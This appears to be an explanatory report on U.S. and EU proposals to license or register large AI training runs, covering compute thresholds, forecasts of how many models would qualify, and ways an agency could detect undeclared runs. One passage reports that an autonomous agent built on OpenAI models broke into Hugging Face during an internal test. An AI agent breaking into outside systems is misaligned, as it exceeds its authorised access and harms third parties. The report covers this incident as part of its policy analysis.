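# Licensing AI Training Runs: Whether a Government Agency Could Monitor Them, and Whether AI Could Help Review the Applications

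## What would a license to train an AI model require, and who has proposed one?

A license to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model would be official permission that a developer must get before starting the computation that produces the model. No U.S. federal law requires one. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the most complete design for such a system in April 2024 as a model bill, which is a draft that outsiders write for legislators to borrow from. Members of Congress have since introduced bills with some of the same parts, such as a government review before a model's release or a power to halt a model in an emergency. These bills would give an agency very different amounts of work, and most would let a company start training whenever it wanted.

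### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer starts with weights that produce nonsense, feeds the model text and other data in batches, and has computers adjust the weights after each batch to make its outputs slightly better. This computation is called a training run, and for the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then usually train the model further, either on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by scoring its attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning).

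The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. It equals the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the number of seconds. People write these totals as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) would require owners to report the location of any data center able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a data center would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

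A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. S.5616 and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, both set the threshold at 10^26. Compute is a crude proxy for danger. Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody can test that until the model exists. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, when a license to train would have to take effect.

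The bills also differ in which training counts toward their thresholds. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft counts only the final training run. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so a model could cross the threshold months after its first run ended. The bills have different rules for changing the thresholds, too. The Center's draft would have its agency review the thresholds for the strictest rules every September, S.5616 would have the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the threshold but not lower it.

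### Reporting, registration, licensing and liability

A reporting rule requires a developer to tell the government about events such as the theft of a model's weights, often after they happen. Registration requires the developer to tell an agency who is training what, but not to wait for a reply. Under licensing, which some bills call permitting, the developer may not begin training until the agency approves. Liability requires no filing, but victims or the government can sue if a model causes harm.

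Registration and licensing differ in practice when an agency fails to act. Under registration, developers can keep training even if the agency is a year behind on reading their forms. Under licensing, the same backlog would either stop the industry or lead the agency to approve applications that nobody has examined. Some bills in Congress take a middle approach, in which the developer files before release and the government has a fixed time to review the filing and veto the release.

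A license required only for release would not cover a finished model still inside the company, where staff and other software can use it and thieves can try to copy its weights. An incident in July 2026 shows why that gap matters. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

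### The Center for AI Policy's design

The Center's 2024 draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would create an agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Soon after the draft appeared, the AI policy blogger thezvi reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*, and was sympathetic but had many complaints.

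The agency would sort models into tiers of concern. A model whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP would start as low-concern, and its developer would have no duties. A model at or above 10^24 FLOP would be medium-concern unless it met the criteria for a higher tier. Before training it, the developer would register a plan stating the maximum compute, the model's purpose and where it would be trained, and would then test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), it would become high-concern, and the developer would have to report the result and stop training.

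The draft therefore uses FLOP only to separate the two lowest tiers. A model is high-concern if it has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it is at or very near the frontier of AI development. The permit requirement starts at this tier. The agency would have 12 months to define a higher tier, "extremely high-concern". Rules for deploying models in that tier would follow within 30 months.

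A developer of a high-concern model would need four permits, and each has its own limits:

- The hardware permit covers a particular collection of chips, and a substantial addition to the collection requires a new application.
- The training permit covers one system. If the developer wants features that the original application did not mention, it must apply again.
- The permit for model weights allows the holder to possess one set of weights and no other.
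- The deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a stated group of users. A substantial change to either requires a new permit.

Some applicants could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The draft's examples of eligible systems include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. thezvi objected that this list sorts systems by their intended use, when the danger comes from what the underlying model can do. A company that wanted to use the shorter form would have a reason to describe a general model as a specialised one.

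Everyone else would be scored on rubrics that the agency would write and update at least once a year. An applicant for a training permit would have to describe the most capable system it intends to build and explain why that would be safe. It would also have to offer a theory predicting how the model's capabilities will develop, and a plan for what to do if the prediction is wrong, which might mean halting the run and telling the government. Other items cover the compute budget and schedule, protections against the model escaping during training, and intruder detection. The draft sets no fixed passing score, and the score also depends on the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. A developer could therefore meet every written requirement and still be refused, which thezvi thought left too much room for picking winners and losers.

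Panels of three randomly chosen judges would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The draft calls the members "AI Judges", though they are human officials. A panel could approve or reject an application, attach conditions, or ask for revisions. A refused applicant could appeal to a standing board, which could review the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. The structure looked to thezvi like one for protecting the innocent from wrongful punishment, but he thought the worse mistake in this field was approving a dangerous model. He also noted that the draft itself says the agency may lack the capacity to meet the 60-day deadline.

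To judge that worry, suppose 15 developers each produce four new or substantially changed models a year, and each model needs all four permits, for a total of 240 applications a year. If every panel took its full 60 days, about 40 applications would be open at any moment. The number would be lower if one hardware permit could cover several models, and higher if many small changes counted as substantial.

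Under the draft, training a model after the agency has refused a permit would be a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, but improving a frontier model without ever having applied would be a misdemeanor, with six months to a year. A developer who expected a refusal would therefore run less legal risk by not applying. The draft also adds civil liability, including strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was careless.

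The main reason for licensing is to prevent harm in advance, because a lawsuit can't undo an attack that a model helped someone carry out or recall weights that thieves have copied. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued when announcing the draft that private companies lack the incentives to deal with this risk fully, which implies that someone outside the company must be able to refuse permission.

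The main argument against licensing is that officials would have to approve or reject applications before anyone knows what precautions are adequate. That wide discretion would let them delay newcomers, favour established firms or punish companies they dislike. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's draft an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, the legal term for a government ban on expression before it takes place.

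The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) follows the Center's 2024 draft with the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, in which permitting is "based on independent private audits". In the 2024 draft, private experts advised the judges, and the agency could demand an outside audit as one precaution among several. Basing permits on private audits would move much of the technical work out of the government and make the reliability of each permit depend on the auditor.

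### What the bills in Congress would license

The main bills in Congress differ in what a company would need permission for and what the government could stop, and none copies the Center's four permits.

| Proposal | What would need the government's permission | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's model bill (April 2024) | Hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment, for high-concern models | Any of these |
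| S.5616 (December 2024) | Nothing in advance | Release of a model |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Work as a licensed auditor of the largest developers | Development, release or internal use, for limited periods |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July 2026) | Nothing | Operation of a system, after an incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | No permits until an agency exists | Advanced development, which it pauses |
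| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Release, unless the reviewers miss their deadline | Release of a model |

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S.5616 two weeks before the congressional session ended. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The evaluation could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, measured against what a person could do without such a model. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days, and the Under Secretary in charge could prohibit release if the safeguards fell short. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years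 in prison.

The U.S. Senate text is weaker than a license. It penalizes the release of a model only if the Under Secretary has already prohibited it, so an office that never opened a review would block nothing. It also defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, which excludes a company's own use of its model. Developers would not need permission to start training, but while they trained they would have to follow federal standards on security and on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its flaws.

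The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, not AI developers. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the largest developers would have to hire to assess their safety measures. A "very large" developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold and that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The next tier down, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would have to register, publish a safety framework and pass a yearly compliance audit. The register would list developers, and the summary mentions no duty to register each training run.

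The bill comes closest to controlling training through an emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, including a run in progress, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas a license requires the developer to show that it is safe to proceed.

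*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, criticizes the choice of a new official. It points out that an earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The July text does not mention CAISI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

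Trahan published a new summary on November 19, 2026. The change that drew attention would let more protective state laws stand, whereas the July bill would forbid states to impose their own new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that no full text had followed, so the July text remained the only bill language available.

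The American AI Security Act comes closer to a license, but for releasing a model rather than training it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training before the first release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that a shortage of reviewers would let models through unexamined. The bill would replace a voluntary arrangement under a June 2026 executive order that expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

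The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest, as it would pause advanced AI development until an agency exists. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Under the other bills, developers could continue while officials write the rules, for up to a year under S.5616 and 180 days for the main rules of the FRONTIER Act. Under the pause, any delay in setting up the agency would hold up developers.

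### Plans for the Congress of January 2027

Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, found interest in both parties in ideas from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

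Representative Ted Lieu wants his AI Kill Switch Act passed before he joins the Democratic leadership in January. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Coverage depends on financial thresholds instead of FLOP. Training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Lieu is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Going by that description, it would put new duties on developers but would not require them to get permission before training.

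## How many developers and training runs would have to register?

The number of developers and training runs that would have to register depends mostly on the compute threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, the level in S.5616 and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. agency would probably start with 15 developers or fewer. At 10^24 FLOP, where registration begins in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, about a hundred models worldwide had probably passed the threshold by mid-2025. Both numbers rise every year because training runs keep getting larger while the thresholds stay fixed. Few developers publish how much compute they use, so these counts are based on estimates.

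### Counts at each threshold

The most thorough count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Its staff searched the recent releases of companies with enough chips for a large run, the top of the benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. They found 33 models that they believe took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. These come from seven American developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three Chinese developers (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Only two models are above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels that figure speculative.

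This list is now too short. Its newest models date from mid-2025, and it omits 22 others from that time because there was too little evidence to tell whether they had passed 10^25. It also covers only models that developers have disclosed. A company that trains a model only for its own staff would need a license under the Center's draft, but a search of leaderboards and downloads would not find that model.

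If a developer has published the number of chips and the length of a training run, or the size of the model and its dataset, anyone can estimate the compute fairly well. Otherwise, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. When Epoch's staff tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed at 2 × 10^25 operations could easily be below a 10^25 threshold.

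Only nine of the 33 estimates are labeled "high-precision", and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those three companies made 19 of the 33 models, so outsiders know the least about the companies an agency would deal with most often.

Counts at lower thresholds are older and less reliable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted 19 models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, and 54 above 10^23. It used a database of "notable" models, which have to be widely cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important, so it left out many smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and that fewer than half of them were notable. The figure of about a hundred models above 10^24 in mid-2025 is an estimate,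 the geometric mean of those 324 and the roughly 30 models then above 10^25.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Kumar and Manning forecast the totals in three steps. They first project how much compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assign 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Last, they divide the training share among models of different sizes, using a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, models ten times larger received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. They run this calculation a thousand times with varied assumptions to get a range for each year.

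| Threshold | Models counted | Forecast total, end of 2026 | Forecast total, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 19 (end of 2023) | no forecast | no forecast |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 (mid-2025) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 (mid-2025) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (mid-2025) | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The forecasts are medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets, and they are running totals for the whole world. An agency's yearly work would depend more on the number of new models. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Some would come from developers outside the United States, as did seven of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list.

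Epoch AI used a different method, extrapolating the cost of the largest training run, the efficiency of chips, the length of runs and the number of models released each year. It forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the same date. Epoch's forecast then rises faster, with a median of 80 models by 2028, while Kumar and Manning's median is 47 at the end of 2027. By 2030, Epoch's median is 235 models. Its cautious scenario for that year has 61, with only one or two developers still spending at the frontier, and its aggressive scenario has 528, with somebody building a trillion-dollar cluster of chips.

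Kumar and Manning checked their forecasting method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90 percent range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. For the end of 2024, the method gave 23 AI models above 10^25, and a count at the time found 24, but they had used the real size of that year's largest model as an input.

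2025 is the first year that properly tests the forecasts. The count had reached 33 models by the middle of the year, on course for the forecast of 45 by its end (range 32 to 64). The count above 10^26 was two, which looks low against a forecast of seven (range 3 to 11), though half the year remained. Nobody seems to have published a full count since.

Chip sales offer a rough check on the growth assumption. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The forecast's growth factor of 4.1 is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. The lower one assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25 times a year and that developers use a larger share of it each year. Sales and use are different measures, but the chip figure fits the lower estimate better. If the lower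 estimate is right, the totals may come in somewhat under the medians.

Neither forecast estimates the number of developers, the figure an agency would need first. Many of the new models will come from companies already on the list.

### What governments have estimated

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster of networked computers able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded these thresholds. Zero was a serious possibility because all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold would also have covered owners of large data centers who don't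 train models themselves.

Under the rule, companies would have emailed the Bureau each quarter about runs and clusters planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-team test results, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to keep confirming that for seven quarters. The Federal Register notice estimates the companies' combined burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. The estimate leaves out the time officials would spend reading the answers. The government has since abandoned the rule.

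The European Union requires notification at a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the EU's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

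The European Commission describes the companies concerned only as "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's voluntary code on these duties wrote, in a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

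It had not committed to doing so by April 2026. That month, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Article 52 of the Act (as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models. A complete list would replace much of the guesswork about the European market.

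The American upper bound of 15, the European assumption of 5 to 15 and Epoch's figure of 12 developers are suspiciously close, because they refer to different thresholds and dates. The European experts were thinking of the most advanced developers, and the fixed threshold of 10^25 was already becoming a worse match for that group when they wrote.

### Ways to shorten the list

The simplest way to limit the number of registrations is to raise the threshold as models grow, which the FRONTIER Act would allow. The median forecast is that two models will have reached 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 27 by the end of 2028, so officials would have to keep raising the threshold.

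Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest model trained so far. Kumar and Manning give the example of a regulator that covers, for the next three months, any model within a factor of ten of the largest one. Their median forecast for this rule is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35. Narrowing the factor to about three gives six to eight a year. The count stays flat because the threshold rises with the size of the largest model.

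Under the factor-of-ten rule, Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations would put the line at 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate are above it, and they come from five developers, all American. But before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest released model with an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25, which would have put the line at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3's release would have raised the threshold for every developer about ninefold, and the agency would have had to know the size of that run to set the new line.

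A rising threshold also stops covering models that have become no safer. Better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability each year, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. At those rates, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. If the danger comes from an absolute ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold ought to fall over time, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise it.

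Revenue tests exclude small companies directly. Some state laws, including California's, apply their heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold for its "very large" developers. Such a test would probably remove Inflection, a start-up with two models at the 10^25 threshold, from the list. It spares companies that could not easily afford the paperwork and leaves the agency with a handful of well-staffed firms.

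But a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. A start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing could train a frontier model without meeting the test, and so could a university consortium with public money. Developers also train models before earning revenue from them. xAI, founded in 2023, trained the first model that Epoch places above 10^26, and a test based on the previous year's sales might have missed the company unless the rule also counted the revenue of its affiliates. The government knows least about the safety practices of new developers training their first frontier model.

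The EU instead lets developers contest their listing. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can submit evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects it. This fits the risk better than a fixed cut-off, but officials have to read every submission. If most models that pass 10^25 FLOP in the next few years are behind the frontier, most of their developers will have a reason to submit evidence.

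### Why FLOP has become a weaker guide

Developers used to spend nearly all of a model's training compute on the first long run, so that run's compute was close to the model's total. Now they keep adding compute afterwards through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Just over 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of later training would take such a model past the 10^26 threshold, though neither stage would reach it alone. A rule that counts only the first run would miss this model. The FRONTIER Act adds the stages together, as the Bureau's definition of training also did, but the developer then has to track its total over months and file when it crosses the threshold.

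Distillation creates the opposite problem, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one picks up much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. Unless a rule counts the compute that produced those outputs, the small model can stay below the threshold. Small versions of frontier models are already common. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably under 10^25 FLOP, while o1 and o3 are probably over it.

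Developers also get better answers by using more compute when a model is in use, for instance by letting it reason at length before it replies. Training thresholds don't count this compute. In the forecast above, compute outside training, which also includes research experiments and ordinary use by customers, rises from 60 percent of all AI compute in 2025 to 70 percent in 2027. Using more compute to answer makes training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI could not infer the training compute of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores, because the scores reflect both training compute and the extra compute the models use to answer.

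Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. The EU treats a company that does this as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the cutoff for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the cutoff for modifying it is nearly 1.3 × 10^25. A company could retrain it with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute. An American agency that used the same test would get almost no filings from modifiers, including the ones it had most reason to worry about.

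No public compute estimates exist for the 2026 frontier models whose developers have not released the weights. The agency would have to get the first figure from the developer. Checking that figure and finding undeclared runs is a separate problem.

### From developers to applications

The number of filings also depends on how many new or changed models each developer has in a year and how many licenses each model needs. The example of 240 applications assumed 15 developers, four new or changed models each, and the four permits in the Center's draft. The 15 matches the Bureau's upper bound, but four models a year is harder to justify. The 33 models on Epoch's list came out over roughly 26 months, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. That is about 15 a year, or little more than one per developer. OpenAI released the most, with eight, or nearly four a year.

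That list leaves out most updates. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned variants separately, and it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Developers now update models often. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included tests of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose version numbers suggest a series of smaller releases. If updates count, four new or changed models a year is plausible for a frontier developer. Updates would then produce most of the work, because the example has 60 models a year from 15 developers, while the median forecast for 2026 is about 17 new models above 10^26 worldwide.

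With 150 developers, the same arithmetic gives 2,400 applications a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be unlikely to cover that many developers for some years, but a threshold of 10^24 could, and so could a rule that included companies modifying open-weight models. The agency would have to decide about ten applications every working day, compared with about one if it received 240 a year. If each application took the 60 days in the Center's draft, nearly 400 would be open at any time, compared with about 40.

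The definition of a "substantial modification" can move these totals as much as the number of developers does:

| Rule | 15 developers | 150 developers |
|---|---|---|
| All four new or changed models need all four permits | 240 | 2,400 |
| One hardware permit a year covers all of a developer's models | 195 | 1,950 |
| One model a year is new, and updates need no permit | 60 | 600 |
| Every monthly update counts as a new model | 720 | 7,200 |

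The workload from the same 15 developers is 12 times larger under the strictest rule than under the most lenient. The EU is at the lenient end for the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says the original developer's later changes never create a new model because they are part of the same model's life cycle. The Center's draft is closer to the strict end, since each weights permit covers one set of weights and further training produces another.

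Developers could easily exploit a lenient rule for updates if the license were the only check. A developer could get approval for a modest model, train it further with reinforcement learning for a year, and end up with a much more capable model than the one in the application.

A fast-track form like the one in the Center's draft reduces the reading but not the number of filings. If 135 of the 150 developers made systems that qualified for the short form, the agency would get 2,160 short forms and 240 full applications. At under two pages each, the short forms would total fewer than 4,320 pages a year, which a small office could read. The risk is that some systems would be sorted into the wrong group. If 5 percent of the short forms described systems that should have had a full review, 108 applications would get through on two pages, nearly half as many as the agency fully reviewed. thezvi's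 objection to sorting systems by intended use suggests that the share could be higher.

An agency could avoid deciding which updates are substantial by tying new filings to something it can count. The EU's code already does this in part. Developers who sign it commit to light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they can define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. A license could likewise require a new application whenever a model's total training compute had grown by half. A model licensed at 10^26 FLOP would need new applications at 1.5 × 10^26 and 2.25 × 10^26. A developer that tripled the model's compute over a year would file two more applications, however many updates it released.

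## Could an agency detect a large training run that nobody reported?

An agency could probably find an unreported run of 10^26 FLOP inside the United States if it had chip sellers' records and the developer was not trying hard to hide it. A run of that size takes tens of thousands of chips and roughly 50 megawatts (MW) of power. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only a few hundred chips, which fit in an ordinary commercial building, so the agency would mostly depend on tips.

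A developer could run undeclared training in a data center the agency knows about or in one it doesn't. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treat these as separate problems because detecting each requires different evidence. Meters and chip logs help mainly with known data centers. To find the others, the agency would have to track chips, buildings or people.

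### The size of a run in chips and megawatts

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for monitoring training, uses a speed of 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI data centers. Chips average less than their top speed over a whole run because they wait for data and for each other. At 35 percent of top speed, each H100 would perform about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so completing 10^26 operations in that time would take about 37,000 chips.

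Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, or 1 kilowatt (kW) each. If each chip is instead assumed to draw 1.4 kW, to allow more for cooling and other equipment, 37,000 chips would draw about 51 MW.

| Size of a 90-day run | H100s needed | Power at 1.4 kW a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 51 MW |
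| 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3) | 169,000 | 237 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 370,000 | 514 MW |

The 35 percent and the 1.4 kW are working assumptions. If the average speed is 25 to 50 percent of the maximum and each chip draws 1 to 1.4 kW, the 10^26 run needs 26,000 to 51,000 chips and 26 to 72 MW. Doubling the length of the run halves both the number of chips and the power needed.

Newer chips are faster, so the same run needs fewer of them. In one estimate, Shavit assumed future chips three times as fast as the H100. About 12,000 of those would be enough for the 10^26 run, and if each drew twice as much power as an H100, the site would need about 34 MW. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often count in "H100-equivalents", where one faster chip counts as several H100s.

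### Chip sales and ownership records

The agency's best starting point would be the companies that make and sell the chips, because there are few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. With the sellers' records, officials could list the first buyer of nearly every large batch of chips.

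Even without those records, Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could carry out 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, though they are presumably scattered among many owners.

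Sales records go out of date when owners resell chips or move them. Shavit proposed a directory that would link each chip's serial number to its current owner, with random inspections to confirm that the owner still has the chip. If chips went missing on the way from the factory, the last recorded holder would be responsible for them.

A directory of chips would start out incomplete, because nobody registered the chips already sold. Their share of the total would shrink quickly if sales kept growing. At the 2.25-fold yearly growth in Kumar and Manning's lower estimate, the chips that exist today would make up about a fifth of the total in two years.

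Ownership records do not show how a company uses its chips. A company with 37,000 of them might be using them to train a model or to answer customers' questions, so the agency could use the records to identify which companies to ask.

### Cluster registers and cloud customer checks

S.5616, a Senate bill that has since lapsed, would have required owners to register data centers with at least 100,000 H100s, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report. But 37,000 H100s can reach the bill's threshold for models in 90 days. A data center just under the reporting limit could reach that threshold in about 33 days without its owner having to report anything.

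This gap might be smaller, because the U.S. Senate text counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their numerical precision, and chips perform more operations per second at lower precision. But the register as written does not match the rule it was meant to support. A threshold of 10^19 operations per second, or 10,000 H100s, would cover any single site that could finish a 10^26 run in less than about eleven months.

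*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned policy memo from the early days of ChatGPT, sets a much lower threshold. Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a license, and would have to monitor the chips and report large training runs. At the speeds assumed here, 1,000 H100s would take nine years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule would leave plenty of margin. It would also cover many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide have enough power for 1,000 H100s, though most of them do not house AI chips.

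A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider, in which case the sales records show only the provider. But the provider knows how much each customer uses, and a 10^26-operation run on H100s takes about 79 million chip-hours, which is hard to overlook.

S.5616 would have required cloud providers and chip sellers to check the identities of foreign customers only. They would have collected each customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and the place where it would use the product, and reported transactions that might threaten national security. An American start-up renting 37,000 chips would not have triggered these checks. To find unreported runs, the agency would need reports on any customer, American or foreign, whose total use was approaching the threshold. It would also have to combine reports from different providers, since each one sees only its own sales.

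### Satellite images and power use

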